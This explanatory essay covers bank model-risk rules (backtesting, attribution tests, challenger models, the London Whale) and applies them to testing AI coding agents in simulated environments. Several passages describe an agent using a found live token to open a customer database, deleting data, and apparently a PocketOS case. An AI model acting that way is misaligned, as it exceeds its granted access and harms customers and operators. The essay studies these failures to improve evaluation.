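Bank capital rules give banks less choice than SR 26-2 does in how to test their models. Capital is shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, and regulators set the minimum each bank must have. Large banks may use their own risk models to calculate part of that minimum, so a model that understates risk saves them money. Regulators therefore fix in advance how a bank must measure its model's errors and how much large errors will cost it.

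Most of these rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards take legal effect only when a country adopts them. The committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) first tied capital requirements to a model's track record.

### Counting the days when losses exceed the forecast

The record concerns *value at risk*. If $L$ is a bank's trading loss over the next day, its 99% value at risk is the smallest amount $v$ for which

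$$\Pr(L > v) \le 0.01$$

A bank with a value at risk of $10 million should lose more than that on about 1 trading day in 100. Each day with a larger loss is an *exception*. A correct model averages 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, which is about a year. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* uses the number of exceptions to set a multiplier.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
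|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber (formerly "yellow") | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

The multiplier applies to the recent average of another of the model's outputs, *expected shortfall*, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes. If the recent average is $100 million, the bank needs $150 million of capital with four exceptions, $170 million with five and $200 million with ten. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model.

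The bank keeps two counts of exceptions, one using its actual results and one using the results it would have had if it had not traded that day, and the higher count applies. A day for which the bank can't produce a result or a forecast counts as an exception, so the bank can't lower its count by losing data.

How well does this identify bad models? If each day has the same probability $p$ of an exception, whatever happened on other days, the chance of exactly $k$ exceptions is

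$$\Pr(X=k) = \binom{250}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{250-k}$$

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* calculates these odds for models with different true coverage, which is the share of days on which the loss stays within the forecast.

| True coverage | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (a correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
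| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, and a model with 97% coverage stays in it about 13% of the time. Moving the boundary reduces one of these errors but increases the other. If supervisors rejected models at seven or more exceptions instead of five or more, they would wrongly reject only 1.4% of correct models but accept 37.5% of those with 97% coverage. The Committee therefore decided against a single threshold. In the amber zone, the bank normally faces a higher capital requirement, but it can also give its supervisor further evidence about the model.

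If losses exceed a model's forecast twice as often as they should, the model still has a 44% chance of a green result. The limits for a single trading desk are even looser. A desk loses the right to use its model after more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. Under the 99% limit alone, a desk that has exceptions five times as often as it should would keep its model in about half of all years.

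The penalty is meant to restore 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. If losses follow a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 1.13 times the 98% loss, so the multiplier should rise from 1.50 to 1.70. Large market losses are usually more common than a normal distribution implies, which calls for a bigger increase. For Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common choice for market returns, the increase would be 25% instead of 13%. The Committee says it took such "fat tails" into account, but every multiplier in the table is within 0.02 of the value for a normal distribution.

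### What a count of exceptions misses

A bank can avoid exceptions by overstating its risk. Pérignon, Deng and Wang looked for this in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (2008), using the published results of Canada's six largest commercial banks. Correct models would have produced about 74 exceptions over the 7,354 trading days in their sample, but the banks had two.

The capital rules give banks little reason to overstate their risk. A bank that inflates its risk figures by a third needs a third more capital, the same increase that ten exceptions would bring. Pérignon and colleagues attribute the overstatement partly to extreme caution and partly to banks underestimating how much gains in one business offset losses in another. Overstating risk is less dangerous than understating it, but it makes the backtest much less informative. If a bank's value-at-risk figure is normally far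 too high, its actual risk can grow a good deal before any exceptions appear.

Banks can also understate their risk when capital is scarce. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found that after a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its reported risk levels more often in the following quarter. The multiplier raises a bank's capital requirement only after these exceptions occur, so a bank that is short of capital now may accept a higher requirement later.

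The number of exceptions also doesn't reflect the size of each loss. If value at risk is $10 million, a loss of $11 million and a loss of $500 million each count as one exception. Basing capital on expected shortfall partly addresses this, because expected shortfall depends on the size of the worst losses. But the backtest still only counts exceptions, so a model can pass while badly underestimating the worst losses.

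The historical record is too short to check estimates of very rare losses. For example, banks must estimate how much they could lose if companies whose bonds they trade went bankrupt, using a figure that losses should exceed in only one year in 1,000. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take about 3,000 years of records without a year of larger losses. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* acknowledges that ordinary backtesting "will not be possible" here, and has banks rely more on stress tests, sensitivity analysis and scenarios, including scenarios worse than anything in the historical record. These methods can expose an implausible model, but they can't confirm a 1-in-1,000 estimate.

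### Comparing the risk model with the pricing model

A bank usually has two models of the same investments. Its traders use a detailed pricing model to value them every day. The risk model has to revalue them under many possible market conditions, so it often uses approximations and leaves out some *risk factors*, the market rates and prices that affect their value. The *profit-and-loss attribution test* measures how much these simplifications matter.

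Each day, the bank takes the positions it held the evening before and calculates how much the day's market movements changed their value. It does this once with the pricing model, which gives a result $H$, and once with the risk model, which gives $T$. After 250 days it compares the two series for each trading desk, using two statistics. The first is Spearman's rank correlation. The bank ranks the days from worst to best in each series and calculates the correlation between the ranks $R_H$ and $R_T$:

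$$r_S = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R_H, R_T)}{\sigma_{R_H}\,\sigma_{R_T}}$$

The second is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$KS = \max_x |F_H(x) - F_T(x)|$$

where $F_H(x)$ is the share of days on which $H$ was at most $x$, and $F_T(x)$ is the same for $T$.

| Zone | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Green | $r_S$ above 0.80 and $KS$ below 0.09 | None |
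| Amber | Neither green nor red | Capital surcharge |
| Red | $r_S$ below 0.70 or $KS$ above 0.12 | The desk must use the standardised approach |

The standardised approach is a formula written by regulators, and it often requires more capital than a bank's own model. A desk in the red zone can return to its own model only when it is back in the green zone and has stayed within its exception limit for the past 12 months. The amber surcharge is the gap between the standardised and modelled requirements, multiplied by half the amber desks' share of the standardised requirement. If the standardised requirement is $300 million, the modelled one is $200 million, and amber desks account for 40% of the standardised requirement, the surcharge is 20% of the $100 million gap, or $20 million.

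The two statistics detect different faults. Suppose the risk model shows exactly half of every gain and loss. It ranks the days perfectly, so the correlation is 1, but its results are too tightly bunched. If they are normally distributed, $KS$ is about 0.16, which is in the red zone. A model that produced the right results on the wrong days would have a $KS$ of zero and a correlation near zero.

The attribution test can miss a milder error. If the risk model shows every gain and loss at three-quarters of its size, the correlation is still 1 and $KS$ is only about 0.07, so the desk will often be in the green zone. Backtesting is much better at detecting this error. A value at risk that is a quarter too low produces exceptions on about 4% of days, or ten a year, and the table of odds suggests that a model with 96% coverage would rarely stay green. However, the attribution test can reveal an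 omitted risk factor that has not yet caused a large loss. The Committee describes the two tests as complementary.

The main complaint about the attribution test is that good models fail it. Suppose a desk's results typically vary by $1 million a day, and its risk model differs from the pricing model by a random error of about $100,000. The rank correlation is about 0.99. If another desk has the same model error but has offset its risks so well that its results vary by only $100,000 a day, the correlation falls to about 0.69, just inside the red zone. Yet the second desk is much less risky, and its model is no less accurate in dollars.

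The result is defensible, since the second desk's model tracks that desk's own gains and losses poorly. But a supervisor who wants to know whether the bank has enough capital should care more about the error in dollars. The test also compares the risk model with the pricing model, so a desk will pass if both contain the same mistake.

### Risk factors with too few real prices

The attribution test says little about a price that hardly ever moves because hardly anyone trades. For these, the Basel Committee restricts what a bank may model at all. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a risk factor can go into the expected-shortfall model only if the bank has one of the following:

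- at least 24 real prices over a year, with no 90-day period containing fewer than four
- at least 100 real prices over the past 12 months

A price is real if it comes from a transaction between independent parties or from a quote that commits someone to trade. The bank can't count its own valuations, and it can count only one price per day. Besides having enough real prices, it must satisfy its supervisor that the data are suitable for the model.

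A risk factor that fails is *non-modellable*, and the bank must base its capital for that factor on a stress scenario instead of its model. The scenario must be at least as severe as the model would be for a modellable risk factor in a period of market stress. If the bank can't produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss.

Suppose a bank owns $5 million of a small company's bonds, which trade 15 times a year. If the supervisor accepts a scenario in which the bonds lose 30% of their value, the bank needs $1.5 million of capital for that risk. If the supervisor rejects the scenario, the bank needs $5 million. The bank can reduce this charge by finding more real prices for the bonds or by selling them, but not by arguing that its model is sophisticated.

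The rule also works together with the attribution test. The Committee points out that a bank could try to bring its risk model closer to its pricing model by adding more detailed risk factors, but would then have to find enough real prices for each of them. If the bank instead left an awkward risk factor out of the risk model, the gap between the two models would widen, because the pricing model would still include it.

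Critics say the rule treats too many ordinary risks as unknowable. *CP9/26* (2026), a consultation by the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), accepts part of this. It reports that non-modellable risk factors account for a material part of modelled capital requirements, and that the rule doesn't distinguish well between infrequent prices and unobservable ones. The PRA proposes to lower the minimum from 24 prices to 16 for less liquid risk factors, which already have higher capital requirements. It would also let banks keep some factors with too few prices in the model if the other data are sound and the bank pays an additional charge.

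The EU has gone further. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), two verifiable prices a year would be enough until the end of 2029. In exchange, the bank must assume that it would take longer to exit the position. It divides 250 by the number of prices and rounds up to the next standard period, so five prices give 60 days. Risk grows roughly with the square root of time, so the 60-day figure is about 2.4 times the 10-day one. This gradual penalty avoids a sudden jump in capital at the 24th price. But two prices a year give almost no evidence of how far a price can fall, and a longer period only scales up the bank's existing estimate. According to the consultancy iason, the European Central Bank (ECB) warned that the relief may be too broad and encourage window dressing.

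### Margins for errors that remain

Some errors are too rare to count and not serious enough to rule out a model. Under European rules, banks add a margin to the estimate to cover them.

For credit models, Article 179 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires a *margin of conservatism* related to the expected range of estimation errors. The worse the data and methods, the larger the margin. The European Banking Authority (EBA), in its 2017 guidelines on estimating default rates and losses, has banks correct any known bias first and then calculate a margin for each of three sources of uncertainty:

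- **Category A:** known flaws in the data or method
- **Category B:** changes in lending standards, the bank's appetite for risk or other conditions that make past data less representative
- **Category C:** general estimation error, which exists even with perfect data

The bank adds the three amounts together. Suppose the bank in the earlier example estimates a 2% default rate on its personal loans from 5,000 past loans. The standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, and the bank uses that figure for category C. It adds 0.2 points because some income records are missing and 0.3 points because it has started accepting applications through a website. It must then calculate its capital as if 2.7% of borrowers would default.

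In that example 3% of borrowers defaulted in the first year, so the margin would have covered most but not all of the error. The 0.3 points for the website was only a judgement. The bank chooses these figures and its supervisor reviews them, so the protection depends on both recognising the uncertainty. The rule does give the bank a reason to improve, because the bank pays for missing records until it fixes them, while it could ignore a warning in a validation report at no cost.

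*Prudent valuation* applies a similar idea to investments that have no reliable market price. Two reasonable models may value the same investment differently, and a bank could report the higher value as its wealth. Under the EU's Delegated Regulation 2016/101, the bank must, where possible, value the position with a range of plausible models and settings. It then finds the price that it is 90% confident it could match or better when selling or closing the position.

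Suppose a bank's accounts show a contract at $10 million, and ten equally credible models value it at 9.2, 9.5, 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4 million. Nine of the ten give at least $9.5 million, so the prudent value is $9.5 million, which is $0.5 million less than the accounts show. A bank normally adds up these differences for model risk across its valuations and deducts half the total from its capital, because the valuations are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The deduction is automatic and increases as the models disagree more.

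The regulation sets the confidence level at 90% but lets the bank choose which models are plausible. A bank that considers only similar models will get a narrow range and a small deduction. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed for agents has the same weakness if the true theory is missing from its list. Prudent valuation is also less cautious than the guardrail about the models it includes, because it ignores the worst tenth of the range.

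### Which rules apply in 2026

The two kinds of margin are in force in the EU, and the UK kept versions of both after it left. Backtesting has affected capital in the EU, the UK and the US for many years, under older rules with a multiplier that rises from 3 to 4, proportionally the same increase as from 1.50 to 2.00. The attribution test and the rule on unobserved risk factors belong to the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, a reform that the Basel Committee first adopted in 2016 and that the largest markets have repeatedly delayed.

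| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| New rules for banks' own market-risk models | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Attribution test | For monitoring only until the end of 2029 | For monitoring only in the first year; the PRA proposes three years |
| Minimum number of real prices | 24, reduced to 2 until the end of 2029 | 24; the PRA proposes 16 for less liquid risk factors |

The European Parliament and the Council were still examining the EU's relief measures in August, LexBlog reported. The measures take effect in January unless either institution objects (A&O Shearman, *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks*, 2026). UK banks can keep using their existing models under the old rules during 2027 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). In the US, a March 2026 proposal includes a revised market-risk rule based on the same reform (Debevoise, 2026). The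 Federal Reserve (2026) took comments on the proposal until 18 June.

Canada and Japan have already implemented the reform. The European Commission notes that some countries use the attribution test only for monitoring, and that several desks have had trouble passing it even when the model may not be at fault. The PRA still considers the test an important safeguard and wants more data before it settles the thresholds. Wilkes (2026), in *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*, reports that participants at an October workshop discussed possible changes to the test.

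Few banks want to use their own models under the new rules. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which are already subject to the rules, both chose the standardised approach. The PRA calls the number of UK firms planning to use models "surprisingly small". Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, reports that the EU's relief has done little to change banks' minds. Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, found that risk managers expect further reform to increase model use only slightly.

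Another reason is the output floor, a separate rule that will eventually stop a bank's total requirement from falling below 72.5% of the standardised figure, which limits what the bank can save by modelling. But the PRA and the Commission both regard the new tests as part of the problem. The standardised formula can also misjudge a bank's risk, and a bank that relies on it doesn't have to pass a backtest or an attribution test that could reveal the error.

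## Do challenger models catch mistakes that the first model makes?

A challenger model is a second model of the same thing, built differently and used to test the first. This test can miss a mistake that both models share, just as a trading desk can pass the attribution test when its two models share a mistake.

Banks use challenger models in three ways. A bank may run one alongside its current model and switch if the challenger predicts better, as in the earlier credit example. It may keep its current model and use the challenger as a benchmark. Or, as in prudent valuation, it may use the spread between several reasonable models to measure how uncertain an estimate is. Deciding whether to switch requires a record of real outcomes. The other two uses don't, which makes them attractive for harms too rare to observe. However, they can reveal an error only if it makes the models' results differ.

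### How far reasonable models disagree

In March 1997 the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi announced a loss of $83 million because its pricing model had overvalued a portfolio of swaps and options on US interest rates. Cont (2006), in *Model uncertainty and its impact on the pricing of derivative instruments*, mentions this case and proposes a way to measure the danger in advance. The bank collects a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of pricing models that all reproduce the market prices of actively traded contracts. It then uses each of them to value a contract $X$ that has no market price, and takes the gap between the highest and lowest values:

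$$\mu(X) = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} V_Q(X) - \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} V_Q(X)$$

Cont gives an example with two pricing models. An asset's price moves continuously in one and sometimes jumps in the other. The bank uses both to value an ordinary call option, which is a right to buy the asset at a fixed price on a set date, and a "knock-out" call, which becomes void if the price reaches a certain level before then.

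| Contract | Continuous prices | Prices with jumps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call | 3.54 | 3.54 | 0 |
| Knock-out call | 2.73 | 1.63 | 1.10 |

The two pricing models' values for the knock-out call differ by 40% of the higher value. An ordinary call's payoff depends only on the price at expiry, while a knock-out call's payoff also depends on the path the price takes before then. The models agree on ordinary calls across a wide range of strike prices and expiry dates, so checking more ordinary calls would not have revealed the difference.

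The models in the set must fit market prices, because otherwise anyone could widen the gap by adding an absurd model. Cont considers averaging the models instead, but users would then have to assign each model a probability, which few could do.

A company could apply the same measure to its coding agent. Suppose it has two copies of the booking website, and both reproduce every response recorded from the live site. In one copy a stray token opens nothing important, and in the other it opens the customer database. The agent might do harm in 1 in 10,000 jobs on the first copy and 1 in 200 on the second. The company should use the higher figure until someone finds out what the real tokens open.

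Disagreement also varies over time. In *Model Risk of Risk Models* (2014, final version 2016), Danielsson, James and colleagues applied six common methods of estimating a 99% value at risk to the S&P 500 share index for every trading day from 1974 to 2012. For each day they divided the highest estimate by the lowest, so perfect agreement gives a ratio of 1. They also repeated the exercise leaving out one method at a time. The last column leaves out Student-t GARCH, a method that responds to recent volatility and assumes that extreme losses are fairly common.

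| Period | Ratio for all six methods | Without Student-t GARCH |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 1974–2012 | 1.76 | 1.64 |
| Peak, 1987 crash | 9.52 | 9.52 |
| Peak, 1990–91 recession | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Peak, 1998 hedge-fund crisis | 4.73 | 2.96 |
| Peak, 2001 recession | 2.02 | 1.73 |
| Peak, 2007–09 recession | 6.74 | 4.44 |

The study's statement that the choice of methods barely affects the ratios is true of the average, but one method accounts for about a third of the peak ratio in both 1998 and 2007–09. Without that method, the others still disagreed far more in those crises than on an average day. Lazar and Zhang's *Model Risk of Volatility Models* uses a different measure and also finds that model risk rises after crises, especially for models that fit badly.

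Danielsson and colleagues attribute the methods' agreement in calm markets partly to how the methods were selected. The methods became standard because they worked in normal times, and banks might have dismissed any that gave very different answers. They treat past data and sudden shocks differently, but this matters little until the market changes abruptly.

Selection can affect test environments too. If engineers adjust two copies of a website until both reproduce ordinary jobs, the copies will agree on them, but this agreement is weak evidence about anything else. Evaluators would learn more by comparing how the copies handle expired tokens, half-finished backups and an overloaded database.

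### When both simulators miss the same failure

Suppose two simulators each miss a fraction $m$ of the failures that would happen in the real setting. For a given failure, let $X_1$ be 1 if the first simulator misses it and 0 otherwise, and define $X_2$ in the same way for the second. The probability that both miss it is the average of $X_1X_2$. The covariance of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is that average minus $m^2$, and each has a variance of $m(1-m)$, so their correlation is

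$$\rho = \frac{\Pr(\text{both miss}) - m^2}{m(1-m)}$$

Rearranging gives

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

If each simulator misses 10% of failures and their errors are independent, the two together miss 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the two together miss $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 5.5\%$. The second simulator then catches only 45% of the failures that the first one misses, instead of 90%.

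Making both simulators more accurate does not solve the problem if they still tend to miss the same failures. If each misses only 1% of failures but the correlation between their misses is still 0.5, the second catches just under half of the failures the first misses.

A single missing feature can produce a correlation of 0.5 between two simulators' misses, even if neither builder copied the other. Suppose 1 real failure in 19 involves a live password, and both simulators miss it because neither contains live passwords. Each also misses 5% of the other failures, independently. Each simulator then misses 10% of all failures, and 5.5% are missed by both, which gives a correlation of 0.5.

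### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Some safety-critical systems run two or more separately written programs for the same task and compare the answers. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnect if the outputs of their two programs differ by too much. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that such programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the 27 finished programs then went through a million more.

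Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs' failures had been independent, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a wrong answer when the arithmetic has limited precision. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them.

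The experiment clearly contradicts the assumption that programs fail independently, but it does not undermine the case for challengers. The published counts imply that, averaged over all pairs, when one program failed, the other also failed about 2% of the time. That rate would have been less than 0.1% if failures were independent. Even so, a second program would have exposed about 98% of the first one's failures, and the correlation between failures was only about 0.02.

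Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students blamed the result on classroom programmers and a casual development process. In their own later experiment, they removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting the programs, and found only one identical pair among those faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that this experiment had not tested independence, and that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Further testing of the six programs had found five more faults, including another identical pair. Shared faults were therefore more common among these five than among the first 82, though the numbers are tiny.

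A NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the original critics took part, also found that faults were not independent. Even so, Cai, Lyu (another of those critics) and Vouk later described the correlation of faults as still open to debate in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. A disciplined process may well remove many faults without making the remaining ones independent.

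The 2% is probably too optimistic for test environments. The students worked from a specification that an earlier experiment had already corrected, and their mistakes were in implementing it. People who build a copy of a workplace must first decide what to include. If two teams both forget that old files can contain live passwords, both copies will miss the same failure, even if neither has a programming error.

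### Challengers built or run by AI

AI makes challengers much cheaper to build. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. The agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. For tests that two or more programs failed, Shape of Code compares the actual number with the number expected if the programs failed independently.

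| Programs | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 27 by students, in Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| 13 by agents, in Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| 18 by agents, in Python | 57 | 424 |
| 17 by agents, in Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs seem to have failed less often overall than the students'. But in Pascal and Rust, the agents' joint failures were about 70 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, compared with about 10 times for the students. The counts were nearly equal in three languages, which suggests that different agents made the same mistake on the same inputs and that changing the language did not help.

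Many test environments also use an AI system to play the tools or the users. Using a different AI system in the second environment may add less independence than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studied several collections of AI systems, the largest with 349, and found that two systems often give the same answer when both are wrong. More accurate systems agreed on their errors more often, which is a concern for evaluators who choose the best available system for each environment. One system from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

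*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found similar overlaps between systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, but its sample of 46 questions is too small to settle much. All these results come from tests in which AI systems answered questions or rated CVs. Nobody seems to have measured how often two AI systems make the same mistake when they imitate a database.

Another result suggests that evaluators should not combine results from several environments by majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 AI systems on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single system scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one system was right, so the vote rejected many correct answers. If an agent passes in four environments and deletes data in a fifth, evaluators should find out why, even though some of these failures will be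 false alarms.

### What would make a challenger informative

Two test environments for the same agent can look quite different and still have a good deal in common.

| What the environments share | A failure that both could miss | A more informative challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Designers, or the description they worked from | The live site has a second delete command that the description omits | Other builders, working from the live site's own records |
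| Data from ordinary working days | The agent repeats a change after a time-out | Data from outages and busy periods |
| An AI system that plays the tools | It invents a harmless error message for an unfamiliar token | The real access-control software, connected to disposable accounts |
| A missing feature | An old file contains a live password | A brief to find jobs that pass on the copy and would fail on the live site |

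The students at two universities made the same mistakes without any contact, so hiring other builders, the most obvious change, may not be enough. New builders, like independent reviewers, will probably help more if they also have different information. If they start from the first team's description of the live site, they will repeat its omissions.

Using real components is more reliable because it removes the need to make assumptions about them. For example, measurements of real lights exposed errors that both smart-home simulators used by Zhan and colleagues had missed. A company can often use the same database software and access rules as the live site, with invented customers. This still leaves out anything peculiar to the live site's files.

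Asking challengers to look for false clearances addresses that gap most directly. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for ways the parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the designs differ. Evaluators could similarly list the first environment's assumptions and try to break each one.

The challenger can then be simpler than a complete simulator. To test the assumption that no file on the copy contains a live password, the company could search the real files for passwords and tokens and check what each one gives access to. This search doesn't require running an agent, and at PocketOS it might have found the token before the agent did.

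Disagreements between the two environments are useful only if the engineers investigate them. If they assume the challenger is wrong each time and adjust it to match the first environment, both will contain the same mistakes. They should check the live site first, then correct whichever environment is wrong.

When a challenger finds no errors, the result is hard to interpret, because the challenger may be bad at finding them. The company can test it on failures that the first environment is known to have missed, taken from past incidents or paired trials. By the rule of three, the challenger must catch about 30 out of 30 to support a claim that it catches at least 90%. Few companies will have 30 examples. Those they do have are failures that somebody has already noticed, and the challenger may do worse on failures that nobody has noticed yet.

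## How independent must the people who check the environment model be?

If a search of the real files finds a live password, somebody has to delay the agent's launch until the company has dealt with it. A search team that also built the copy has a reason not to look very hard if its manager has promised the agent by Friday. Banks have the same problem, because the unit that wants to take a risk often supplies the model that measures it. Regulators ask for effective challenge to counter this, but JPMorgan Chase approved a badly flawed model in 2012 despite having a separate team of reviewers.

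### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. The CIO's London traders took such large positions that others in the market nicknamed one of them the London Whale. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

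In January 2012 the portfolio's growing value at risk pushed the whole bank over its limit for four days in a row. (JPMorgan used 95% value at risk, the loss it expected to exceed on one day in 20.) The bank raised the limit temporarily, and the CIO rushed through a new risk model that immediately cut its reported value at risk from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach without the traders having to reduce their positions, and they went on to take much more risk.

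Value at risk was only one of the CIO's limits, and between January and April it exceeded its limits and warning levels more than 330 times. The Senate report, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), describes the breaches as "largely ignored or ended by raising the relevant risk limit". Traders, risk staff and analysts often attacked the accuracy of the measurements and proposed changes that would lower them.

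JPMorgan's own investigation, the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), found that the employee who built the new value-at-risk model had never built one before and did not get the support he had asked for. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data from one to the next.

One spreadsheet had to measure how much a rate had changed. The modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old rate $r_0$ and the new rate $r_1$, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

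$$\text{intended: } \frac{r_1-r_0}{(r_1+r_0)/2} \qquad\qquad \text{actual: } \frac{r_1-r_0}{r_1+r_0}$$

The intended formula divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the actual one divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended formula gives 9.5% and the actual one 4.8%. Because the sum is twice the average, the error halved every change and made the market look half as volatile as it was. The task force concluded that this probably lowered the calculated value at risk. The error may not explain the whole fall, since the CIO expected lower figures from the new model even if it worked correctly.

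A separate team, the Model Review Group, had to approve the model. It noticed that the manual spreadsheets were prone to error but approved the model anyway, with a plan to automate them later. It required only limited backtesting. After the losses mounted, it discovered that the CIO was using pricing software it had never approved. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had rushed because of pressure from the CIO, which it thought might have made them more willing to overlook the flaws.

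The reviewers would have found the wrong formula if they had recalculated one rate change by hand in the version the CIO used. The task force could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet, so it may have appeared after the review. Approving the version a team submits does not guarantee that the version it runs is correct. An engineer can likewise change a sandbox's network setting the day after a validator approves the sandbox.

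On 10 April the portfolio lost about $400 million, roughly six times the average value at risk the CIO had reported for the first quarter. JPMorgan withdrew the new model on 10 May, went back to the old one and restated the first-quarter average from $67 million to $129 million. In July, JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the CIO's judgement, execution and escalation of problems poor.

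A model can show less risk than its predecessor and still be correct. The CIO thought the old model overstated its risk, and it may have been right. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate investigation, notes that four months after withdrawing the flawed model, the bank made another revision that lowered its overall value at risk by 20%. The timing should have worried the reviewers, because the CIO needed a lower number in January and produced a model that gave it one. Similarly, a company whose agent failed on the copy of the booking website could decide that the copy was unrealistic and change it until the agent passed. The copy may have been unrealistic, but someone who doesn't need the agent to pass should make that decision.

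### Do banks' models favour the bank?

The London Whale is a single case, famous because it went badly wrong, so it doesn't show whether banks' models generally understate risk when that saves capital. To find out, economists have compared the models' estimates with later defaults, other banks' estimates and later trading losses.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studies German bank loans. From 2007 German banks could use their own credit models to set their capital requirements, but they moved to the new system one portfolio at a time. The same bank could therefore have some loans whose capital depended on its own estimates and others whose capital followed a fixed formula. The banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. Loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under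 the formula, yet required less capital.

The financial crisis cannot easily explain the difference between the two groups. Defaults exceeded almost everyone's forecasts during the crisis, which fell in these years, but it also affected the loans under the fixed formula. The interest rates are more damaging, because banks charged more for the loans made under their own models, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. If the bank with the $10,000 personal loans made an error of this size, the actual default rate would be 2.5% to 3% when it forecast 2%, and the bank would underestimate its expected losses on $400 million of lending by $1.2 million to $2.4 million.

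In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Plosser and Santos studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower together. Each bank separately estimates the probability that this borrower will default, so differences between borrowers cannot explain differences between the estimates. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. The pattern also appeared within individual banks as their capital changed, so it is not only due to some banks always being more cautious than others. The estimates from banks with little capital also explained less of the interest rates those banks charged, so the estimates were probably less informative as well as too low.

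Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found a similar pattern in trading, where a bank's losses exceeded its reported risk more often after its equity had fallen. This underreporting was especially frequent at banks with large trading operations and during system-wide financial stress, when supervisors most need accurate figures.

The bias does not always run in this direction, as the Canadian banks that overstated their value at risk show. It can also arise without anyone cheating. Building a credit model involves many choices, such as which years of data to use and how to treat missing records, and each may have several defensible answers. A modeller who always picks the answer that requires the least capital will end up with a biased model, even if every choice is defensible. Engineers who build a copy of a website also make many small decisions, such as how many old files to include or how often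 the database should time out. If the launch depends on the result, these decisions would probably favour launching.

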